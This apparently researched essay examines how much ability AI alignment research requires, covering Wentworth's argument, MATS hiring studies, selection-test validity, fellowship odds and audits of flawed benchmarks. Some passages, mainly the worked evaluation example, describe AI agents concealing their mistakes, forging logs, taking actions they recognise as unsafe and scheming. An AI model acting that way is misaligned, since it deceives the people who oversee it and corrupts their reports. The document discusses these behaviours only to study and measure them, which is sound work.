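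He thinks departures are only part of the explanation, because newcomers also turn away from hard problems while still working on them. His third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. A system guarding a diamond, for instance, could let a thief take it and feed the camera an old picture. Carol briefly wonders how to check the system without trusting any sensor, but she sees nowhere to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

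According to Wentworth, Carol's excuses for working on an easier version of the problem come after she has chosen it. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her version will at least help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. Most often she does not think about the choice at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see how to approach the hard problems. He puts the necessary level at roughly "physics postdoc", a researcher with a doctorate in physics but no permanent post yet. The qualification itself does not matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree. In the comments on the essay, he explained that raw intelligence is necessary, but he chose physicists mainly because they know so much applied mathematics, which helps them notice when a strange problem resembles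 a familiar one and borrow the tools that worked there. He doubts that training can replace years of technical study, and he wants the new recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

The weakest part of the argument is its premise that most alignment researchers are looking in the wrong place. Wentworth assumes this and says that arguing for it properly would take hundreds of pages. Without it, the story of Alice and Bob shows only that researchers tend to stay with work that produces results, as they also do in healthy sciences. Wentworth accepts that the selection argument doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones. One commenter objected that researchers have not shown that eliciting latent knowledge or debate is hopeless, and that people often give up on practical methods at the first apparent obstacle.

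The idea that researchers flinch from hard problems is also hard to test. Wentworth says that people who flinch will always find a justification, and another if somebody refutes the first. But a researcher with a good reason to start with an easier problem would also defend that choice. To tell the two apart, an observer would already need to know whether the easier work was useful.

His account of recruitment is also open to question. He blames student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, for bringing in mostly ordinary science undergraduates. The MATS training programme replied that only about 20% of its participants over the previous four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals.

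Wentworth's evidence that physicists are promising alignment researchers comes largely from his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But physicists who had looked at the problem and found no way to approach it would probably not have attended. The physicists he meets may therefore look so promising because of the same kind of selection he finds among alignment researchers. One commenter asked whether anybody had checked that physics postdocs make progress on the hard problems, rather than spending longer on them without getting anywhere. A fair test would give the same problems to physicists and computer scientists who had not already chosen alignment, then have judges assess their work without knowing who wrote it.

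### Working within an approach and founding one

Much of the dispute is about which kind of research matters. A researcher testing whether a probe for hidden goals works on a second model has a question, a method and a way to recognise success. Someone asking what it would mean for an unfamiliar kind of AI to have a hidden goal has none of these, and may spend years finding a question that anyone can answer. Shah's estimate is about work within an approach that a mentor understands, while Yudkowsky and Wentworth are asking who could found an approach or recognise that all the existing ones will fail.

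Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's list that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. He compares this to a change in neural network design. Early networks mostly passed signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid. Decades later, researchers found that max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. A student can learn to use it in a minute. If alignment has solutions like that, ordinary engineers may be able to apply them even if finding them takes a very unusual person.

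How much founding work the field needs depends on how hard alignment is. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a LessWrong question, is explicitly about the case where alignment is hard and the easiest solution is probably a new kind of AI. Its guess is that, in this case, Yudkowsky is right and paying a young genius would not be enough. Someone who expects current methods to hold up could agree with this guess and still want to hire hundreds of engineers.

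*PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, says that very little research aims directly at the hard case. It takes no position on whether this is good or bad. One commenter agreed that foundational work gets too little attention and saw a real chance that other methods would fail if AI began to improve very rapidly, but thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress does not help.

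It may also be hard to tell at the time which work is founding an approach. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay recalled that many language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was unpopular with many academics. Making such models larger looked unoriginal, but it worked. The commenter thought interpretability might turn out the same way. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

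This concession matters because it makes the ability required depend on the time available. Suppose one researcher's ideas succeed 30% of the time and another's 10% of the time. If each can try only one idea, the first is three times as likely to succeed. If each can try ten, their chances of at least one success are 97% and 65%. Yudkowsky likewise says that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

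A short deadline makes it harder to find a new approach without exceptional talent, but it can also make finding one less valuable. One reader of Wentworth's essay argued that if very powerful AI is five years away or less, a new approach is unlikely to be ready and widely used in time, because the industry will not change direction quickly. On that view, people should improve the methods that companies already use.

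Another critic of Wentworth pointed out that theorists who agree that the core problems matter most still produce different lists of them, so most of the lists must be wrong. A brilliant researcher with the wrong list may pursue a doomed idea for years. The critic thought such pursuits had damaged the field about as much as streetlighting.

### Intelligence, judgement and the word "genius"

Some people think the hard parts of alignment need rare people, but not necessarily exceptionally intelligent ones. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought the work requires good judgement about what makes sense, the creativity to form new concepts, the ability to move between details and the larger picture, and the confidence to believe that others have missed something. Above all, the commenter thought, a researcher must be willing to stay confused for a long time. Einstein, for example, took about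 ten years to get from his first inkling of a theory to the theory itself.

Another reader wanted to believe this but had never seen promising work of this kind from someone who was not visibly very clever. They thought the other qualities might be enough for a person of more moderate intelligence, but pointed out that those qualities are rare too. For example, if a researcher needs five independent traits and must be in the top fifth of people for each, only about one person in 3,000 qualifies, even though none of the traits requires genius. The traits are probably correlated, which would make suitable people more common, but still not plentiful.

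Someone who had screened job applicants in both finance and AI said that alignment researchers more often have to turn a vague worry into a precise problem before they can start, whereas in other areas of machine learning somebody has usually done that already, and that they also have to be their own harshest critics. Both skills are demanding, but people in other fields learn them, and mathematicians and computer security specialists get plenty of practice at self-criticism.

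Others think the search for geniuses does harm. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nobody agrees on what "genius" means, and that recruiters who use the word tend to favour men and people from prestigious schools. It also argued that most discoveries build on many small advances. Before Niels Bohr's breakthroughs on atomic structure, for example, several little-known scientists had published ideas that helped him, including some that were wrong. But the example also supports the other side, since it was still Bohr who made the breakthroughs. When a commenter asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses, the author declined to name any because the judgement would be subjective and unfair to the people concerned.

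*The bar for contributing to AI safety is lower than you think* sets a lower bar than any of these estimates. It argues that people can contribute by reading regularly, joining discussions and giving feedback on other people's ideas, which may eventually lead them to an idea of their own. One commenter agreed, but pointed out that the bar for being paid to contribute is much higher.

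## What research teams hire for and how well they can recognise it

Yudkowsky, Christiano and the others estimated what people could do. Employers' hiring decisions are a different kind of evidence about how much ability research takes. Much of the published evidence comes from MATS, the training programme that disputed Wentworth's account of recruitment. MATS places early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, and has twice interviewed people who run or fund AI safety teams about whom they want to hire.

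### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) is based on interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The interviewers set out to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even those often needed someone who could manage people more than someone with new ideas.

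They sorted researchers into three types. *Connectors* come up with research ideas and choose experiments based on a theory of how AI systems might fail. They give Christiano as an example. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to adjust the next one. *Amplifiers* know enough to do useful research but contribute most as managers or communicators who make other people more productive.

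Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it detects no monitoring. A connector might realise that the model could have learned to recognise tests, and work out what evidence would show whether it behaves well only during them. An iterator might try thirty versions of the experiment in a fortnight and find that the effect disappears when the prompt changes slightly. An amplifier might stop two colleagues from building the same software and make sure the paper gets finished. Few people fit only one type, and experienced researchers are especially hard to classify.

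The needs differed by kind of organisation:

| Who was hiring or funding | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

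The AI companies had long queues of experiments and wanted iterators to run them. Small organisations usually begin with one connector who needs a team to pursue a particular idea, so a second connector with a different idea is of little use to them. At about twenty staff, the founders can no longer manage everyone themselves and start looking for amplifiers. Funders saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted proposals within a few promising directions rather than many speculative new ones. Universities also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

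In the discussion below the report, one of its authors wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The author compared this to physics just after relativity, when, according to a remark often credited to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The comparison fits Shah's view that many people can do useful research within an approach that somebody else has found.

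Connectors were the least sought and, according to yams and colleagues, the hardest to train. People learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long arguments with others who are already good at it, but those people have little time, and many work in places that outsiders cannot easily enter. A new connector may also produce very little for a long while, so funders cannot easily tell whether the training is working. Iterators show results much sooner, although someone from outside the field may need six months or more of study first.

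Most organisations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas, but they did not want more beginners with theories. One interviewee said that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Several growing organisations had also noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and they preferred to hire people who would cooperate with their existing leaders.

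These rankings describe what existing organisations wanted, which can differ from how much one more person of each type would add to the field. One commenter said that asking organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If forty organisations each have one founder and none wants a second, a survey will find no demand for connectors, even if the next one would be most useful starting a forty-first organisation. One author replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

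A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team thought research engineers mattered more than the report suggested, and said the team considered a manager its most important hire at the time. An author answered that one manager lets a team take on five to ten iterators. A team whose most urgent need is a manager can therefore still need far more iterators than managers.

### How a shortage of supervisors raises the bar

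MATS interviewed another 23 people in the last three months of 2025, mostly team leads, founders and hiring managers in technical work, with fewer from governance. By then many talented juniors were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them and so could not absorb them.

Suppose a senior researcher can spend eight hours a week supervising. A newcomer needs four hours of help a week, while an independent researcher, who can already plan and check their own work, needs one. Of forty applicants, five are independent, twenty-five would do useful work with a newcomer's level of help, and ten would not. The team hires the five independent researchers, which leaves three hours, too few for a newcomer. To an outsider, only one applicant in eight seems to have been good enough, although three in four could have done useful work. If a second senior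 researcher arrived with another eight hours, the team could also take two newcomers.

The risk of a bad hire makes teams even more reluctant to take candidates they are unsure about, since a newcomer who proves unsuitable after six months has used about a hundred hours of a senior researcher's time. Hiring no juniors can also prolong the shortage of supervisors, because most senior researchers began as juniors under someone's supervision.

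A high hiring bar is therefore weak evidence that the work needs rare ability. These teams select partly for experience, and someone may become independent after two years of good supervision but never without it. The interviewees did think that *research taste*, the ability to choose promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance, is both essential and hard to teach. But a shortage of people with research taste today does not show how many could develop it.

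Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but could not get approval for more posts. AI companies also filled many jobs with their existing engineers, especially jobs putting safety methods into products. These engineers have to make the model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. That takes years of experience with large software systems, which a short fellowship cannot provide.

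Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also called mentorship the main bottleneck in an interview with the podcast Into AI Safety. But by his own figures, 275 people applied to be mentors for one summer programme, and MATS turned most of them down. Kidd said that at least a hundred of those it could not take were above the programme's standard, and that he refers such people to other programmes. Short fellowships may therefore lack places and money rather than willing mentors. Employing a junior researcher is a longer commitment, so the shortage of supervisors may be worse for jobs than for fellowships.

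Organisations still wanted iterators most in late 2025, but a majority of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI tools took over more of the routine experimental work. If they are right, the 2024 report's ranking will have been a poor guide for anyone who spent those years training. When a commenter asked whether anyone had checked how well that report held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally assessed it, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. The 2024 report is hard to check anyway, because its interviewees' forecasts conflicted. The newer forecast can be tested from the end of 2027.

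Both studies are small, and MATS chose the interviewees based on its own view of the field. People who failed to raise money for an unusual idea, or who left because nobody would hire them, might have described different needs. MATS calls the second study a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative one. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. It runs a fellowship, asked for donations at the end of both reports and moved to three fellowships a year in 2026. The supervision bottleneck is plausible because the mechanism is simple and many growing professions face it, but it is much less certain how much of the high bar it explains.

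### The signals that teams use

Organisations that cannot risk a bad hire want a reference from someone who has worked with the candidate. In the second study, such references counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They help most when the employer knows how the referee judges other people. For example, a recommendation carries more weight if the researcher giving it has supervised ten fellows and recommended only two. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely praise their students highly.

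References may well deserve some of this trust. The United States Office of Personnel Management says in *Reference Checking* that they help to predict job performance, and that they are more useful when employers ask the same job-related questions about every applicant. Organisations in the second study similarly wanted a standard evaluation in which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. However, separate ratings may add less information than expected. In an unsigned online analysis, apparently of selection data from MATS, ratings on four dimensions largely rose and fell together, perhaps because a mentor who likes a fellow's work gives high marks for everything.

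The larger problem is that only people who have already worked with a known colleague can get a reference from one. An equally good researcher in a city without an AI safety organisation has nobody to ask. Fellowships partly solve this by giving newcomers a mentor who can observe them for several months, but they have to choose the newcomers before a mentor has seen their work.

Kidd says MATS picks the people who can most quickly become research leads or help build the field. It does not try to pick those who would gain most from its training. According to yams and colleagues, ten weeks is too short to create a researcher from scratch, so the programme looks for applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". Good results from its fellows therefore show that it selects promising people, but not how much the training added or how the rejected applicants would have done.

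Mentors make the final choices, with help from MATS. Depending on the mentor, MATS may check references, interview applicants, and give them coding tests or sample research tasks. One mentor sets a task that takes about ten hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the applicant yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application that did not lead to an offer, including 13 hours on material for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test.

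Tests of this kind are better at identifying iterators than connectors. In the first study, yams and colleagues thought that if two people get the same score on a timed coding test, the faster one is the stronger iterator. A few interviewees believed that intelligence or coding tests would identify connectors too, but most favoured conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. A three-hour exercise can show whether someone writes sound code, but not whether they would persist with a confusing question for two years and then find a way to make it clear.

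Employers disagreed about how long to watch a candidate. Some said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week *work trials*, in which candidates do the real job, so that they could assess four or five times as many people. A short trial can show whether a candidate fits into the team, but it gives the candidate little chance to choose a bad question, discover the mistake and recover from it.

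### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists measure the *validity* of a hiring method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict performance no better than chance, and 1 means they rank everyone correctly. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a 1998 summary that had guided much of the field. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, by the same group, restated and updated the results the next year. The last column below gives a cautious figure, because validity is lower than this in about one setting in ten.

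| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as finding the bug in a failed experiment.

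Many of the estimates fell because psychologists had been correcting too much for *range restriction*. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be so similar that they barely relate to performance, even if the test would have separated them from the rejected applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They had based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom companies had hired on other grounds and whose scores were usually not much restricted. Critics replied that restriction can matter in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think a large average effect is implausible.

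The estimate for mental ability may still be too high, since a later analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23. The methods that did best were all specific to the job, which supports using realistic research tasks over general intelligence tests. But most of the studies cover ordinary jobs in which a supervisor could judge the results, so we can't tell from them how well any method would identify someone who could found a new approach to alignment.

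The table has no figure for references or work trials, the two signals that AI safety teams value most. Sackett and colleagues give no estimate for references. They also set aside an old figure of 0.44 for job tryouts, which resemble work trials, because it came from a report on the petroleum industry with too little detail to assess. Teams may be right to prefer these signals, but their preference rests more on employers' experience than on measurement.

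Range restriction also makes it hard for a fellowship to judge its own tests. The unsigned analysis of MATS data found that a coding test predicted who got in over three cohorts but not how well they did afterwards, and recommended giving it less weight. But later performance can be compared only among people who got in. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5.5% on that test alone. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.16, which is easy to miss in a group of a hundred or so. MATS also uses other evidence, so the effect there should be smaller. A programme could check a test properly by admitting a few applicants who score low on it but look good in other ways, and seeing how they do.

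### How many able applicants miss out

Far more people apply to AI safety fellowships than the programmes have room for, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field put the acceptance rates of many research fellowships below 3%, based on figures that were still unpublished. MATS seems a little less selective. yeedrag puts its acceptance rate at 5% to 8%, partly from hearsay. An unsigned page, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, apparently part of MATS's review of its own selection, lists about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, or 5.5%.

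A fellowship can accept only 3% of its applicants even if many more are good enough, and some of those it rejects may find a place elsewhere. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten fellowships with thirty places each, every fellowship accepts 3%, but up to 300 people, or 30% of the applicants, can get in somewhere.

Selection errors matter more as the pool grows. The table below shows how many of the 120 applicants who would have performed best get in when 2,200 people apply for 120 places. Like the earlier prediction formula, it assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves. The last row uses the validity that Sackett and colleagues calculated for six common methods together.

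| Method | Validity | Of the best 120, admitted | Of the best 120, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 7 | 113 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 13 | 107 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 25 | 95 |
| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 39 | 81 |

Even the best method in the table misses two-thirds of the best applicants. Some misses are unavoidable, because performance also depends on luck, the project and the mentor. Selection still helps the programme a great deal. With a validity of 0.42, the average fellow would perform better than about 80% of applicants. A programme can therefore be pleased with nearly everyone it admits even if it rejected most of the best applicants.

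Better tests would not help most of the capable people who miss out. Suppose the top fifth of applicants, 440 people, could all do useful research with a mentor. Perfect selection would still reject 320 of them because there are only 120 places. A method with a validity of 0.42 would reject about 380 of them and give about 60 places to other applicants. Applicants also learn very little from a rejection, because a randomly chosen applicant has a 20% chance of being in the top fifth before applying and still has about an 18% chance after being rejected.

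Applying to several programmes improves the odds, but probably by less than it would if each programme's mistakes were independent. In the third row of the table, one of the best 120 applicants has about a 21% chance of getting in. If mistakes were independent, applying to five such programmes would give that applicant about a 69% chance of at least one place. yeedrag advises applicants to polish their answers for MATS because most other fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can mostly be reused. A good researcher who writes a dull application, or who knows nobody in the field to act as a referee, is therefore likely to have the same trouble at all five.

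## Whether designing evaluations is itself demanding work

Evaluations are unusually easy AI safety research to start, so they suit people who have no mentor or fellowship. Anyone with a laptop and access to a model can write twenty test questions in an afternoon. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that this hides how hard it is to write good ones. He regards building evaluations as scientific research and expects their quality to be heavy-tailed, as in most science. He offered this as a concern, not a firm conclusion, but several teams have now checked hundreds of published tests, and their findings give some idea of where designers go wrong and how rare the ability to do better is.

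### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its coding agent, a model that can run programs and edit files with little supervision, hides its mistakes from the person it works for.

The designer first has to define what counts as hiding a mistake. If the agent loses forty customer records and then reports that the job went well, it may be concealing the loss, or it may never have noticed. A usable definition might require that the agent has seen evidence of the loss, that the user would want to know, and that the report leaves it out. Writing such a definition takes careful conceptual thought and some knowledge of how agents work. A typical error is to choose a broad word such as "deception" and apply it to everything that looks bad.

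In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine the *construct validity* of 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% defined that property, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Most of the 445 measure capabilities such as reasoning, and about 8% concern alignment, where disputed terms such as "harmlessness" are common.

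Consulting experts does not always settle a definition. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so he organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Another thought that safety is subjective and that disagreement is part of what a benchmark should record.

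Next, the designer turns the definition into tasks. In one, the agent has to move customer records to a new database, but the script it receives has a fault that drops forty records. Other tasks should vary the kind of mistake, how serious it is and how easily the user could discover it. This takes knowledge of the job, in this case programming, and a good sense of how things go wrong in practice.

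It would be easier to describe the situation and ask the model what an honest agent should do, but the answer would not show how the model would act. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Borrowing existing questions is also risky. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever dataset was easiest to get.

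In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks, such as toxic language. Only two tested for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The agent then needs an environment, with files, a database, a log and perhaps a simulated colleague who answers messages. Building one is mostly routine software engineering, but small flaws can change the result. If the agent lacks permission to open the log, it never learns of the loss, so every run looks innocent. If the customers are called Test User 1 to Test User 500, the agent may treat the job as an exercise. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classified 40 behavioural benchmarks, of which 34 ran in sealed environments and 26 gave agents restricted tools. Sealing is a sensible precaution, but an agent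 with real passwords and a real email account may behave differently.

*Elicitation* means drawing out the model's best performance with suitable instructions, working tools and enough attempts. Suppose the agent can forge a log well enough to fool a reviewer in one attempt out of twenty. A designer who runs the task once has a 5% chance of seeing this happen, and fifty runs raise the chance of seeing it at least once to 92%. The usual error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it did not show it. Elicitation takes experience with models and a lot of persistence.

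Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, called elicitation an unsolved research question in *The Evals Gap* (2024). It pointed out that testers have no principled way to measure how hard they have tried to draw out a model's capabilities. AI companies usually look hard for ways around a model's safeguards before release, yet users have often found one within hours or days.

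A program that scores the runs can check whether records are missing, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent reported honestly, so many designers ask another model to judge the transcripts. If the agent hides its mistake in 2% of 1,000 runs, a judge that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs will flag 67 runs. Only 18 of them are real, and the company will believe that the rate is 6.7%. To avoid this error, somebody has to read the 67 transcripts, which takes patience more than talent.

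A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how serious a failure is. An agent that conceals a misspelt comment and one that conceals a deleted database may get the same score. Of the 210 safety benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

The company should also compare the agent with people. Hiding 12% of its mistakes is more worrying if human contractors hide 1% of theirs than if they hide 15%. A fair comparison requires skill in running experiments on people. The participants need the same tools and time as the agent, and they need something to lose by admitting a mistake, because anonymous volunteers with no reputation at stake would probably be more candid than employees. But the most common error is to leave people out altogether, since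 only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined had a human baseline.

Finally, somebody has to interpret the result. Six concealed mistakes in 50 runs is a measured rate of 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Even an agent that conceals nothing in 50 runs might hide up to about 6% of its mistakes. An introductory statistics course covers these calculations, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the same review included an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

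Working out why the agent left out the loss is harder. Its training may have favoured short, cheerful reports, in which case it would leave out all kinds of bad news. The designer could test this by adding runs in which somebody else made the mistake. If the agent omits other people's mistakes as often as its own, it is probably not covering up for itself. Without this comparison, a designer may mistake a general habit of leaving out bad news for self-protection.

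*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns of this kind of overreading in research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

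In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, says he thinks few people object to the advice in this criticism, such as defining concepts and including control conditions. In his view, people disagree about how far scheming research ignores that advice and how much evaluation quality matters. Mayne argues that quality matters because evaluations influence which threats receive money and researchers, so an exaggerated result diverts both from other threats. He accepts that frightening demonstrations may attract more resources than they misdirect, but expects them to damage the field's credibility.

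### How often design fails

In their review, Bean and colleagues counted good practices that designers had left out, which does not show how many individual tasks are faulty. The best counts of faulty tasks come from three programming and mathematics benchmarks, all of which measure capability, not safety.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from the history of open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after having each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version checked independently by three engineers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the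 tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. For example, one original fix repaired three faults at once. The model received a description of only one fault, but its solution had to pass the tests for all three.

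OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher reviewed their findings, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks. Human engineers, five per task, counted 249.

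FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in twenty. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A revised version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

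| Benchmark | Problems in the set | Faulty problems found | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath, before revision | 350 | 147 | 42% |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is a minimum, because OpenAI examined only problems that its model often failed, and tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems it passed. The FrontierMath figure may include small corrections that left the answer unchanged. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's top tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so the hardest problems were not more error-prone than the rest. It removed a larger share of the top tier, though, perhaps because very hard problems are harder to repair.

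Faulty tasks can distort scores in either direction. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but if the engineers were right, only about 66% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14% were broken tasks that a model still passed. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix was enough. In other cases, a model may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a software feature that the problem description did not mention, and the model correctly identified roughly which version had introduced it.

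OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because tests that reject correct work make its models look weaker. But it published examples that any programmer can check, and it reported the leaked solutions that made its models look stronger.

The three audits do not give an error rate for safety evaluations, but they found that many errors survived even though mathematical answers are either right or wrong and the designers had money and expert reviewers. Errors are harder to find in a test of whether an agent hid a mistake, because it has no answer key for an auditor to correct. Capability tests can also affect safety decisions directly. OpenAI uses them to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, and a test that wrongly rejects good work could make a dangerous model look harmless.

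Even experienced reviewers disagree about what is wrong with a benchmark. In the review of 445 benchmarks, two people independently examined 46, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

### Who can do which part

One person doesn't have to do all seven steps, and shared software handles much of the engineering. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software that loads tasks, gives models access to tools, scores their answers and records each run. Outside programmers have contributed evaluations to a companion collection, Inspect Evals. A competent programmer can convert an existing benchmark to this format without deciding what it should measure. But Apollo estimated in 2024 that running evaluations is often only about a tenth of the total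 effort, in which case most of the work would remain even if software fully automated that step.

Writing questions is also easy to divide among many people. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly a thousand experts. Each contributor had to know one subject very well but needed no experience of designing evaluations. The organisers made the exam difficult by keeping questions that leading models got wrong.

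This kind of filter also concentrates mistakes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. If models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions and never give the wrong answers listed in the key, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. Similarly, as models improve on any benchmark, the designers' errors account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A project with a thousand contributors therefore needs especially good central checking.

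Specialist teams do the parts that are harder to delegate. According to Apollo Research, one suite of good evaluations can take a small team several months of full-time work. In its job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, open until October 2025, Apollo required no formal background or industry experience and welcomed self-taught applicants. But applicants needed to have designed and run experiments, tested alternative explanations for their findings and written well about the results. Apollo also wanted strong Python skills and wide experience of steering language models.

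Apollo's hiring process involved a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews based on the actual work rather than general coding puzzles, and a final interview with the chief executive. Outsiders can apply, but they need a combination of skills that few beginners have. The work can be partly divided, since Apollo offered either a scientist's or an engineer's role depending on the person's strengths. The salary of £100,000 to £200,000 suggests that suitable people are hard to hire, although competition from AI companies for the same programmers would push up salaries even if the skills were fairly common.

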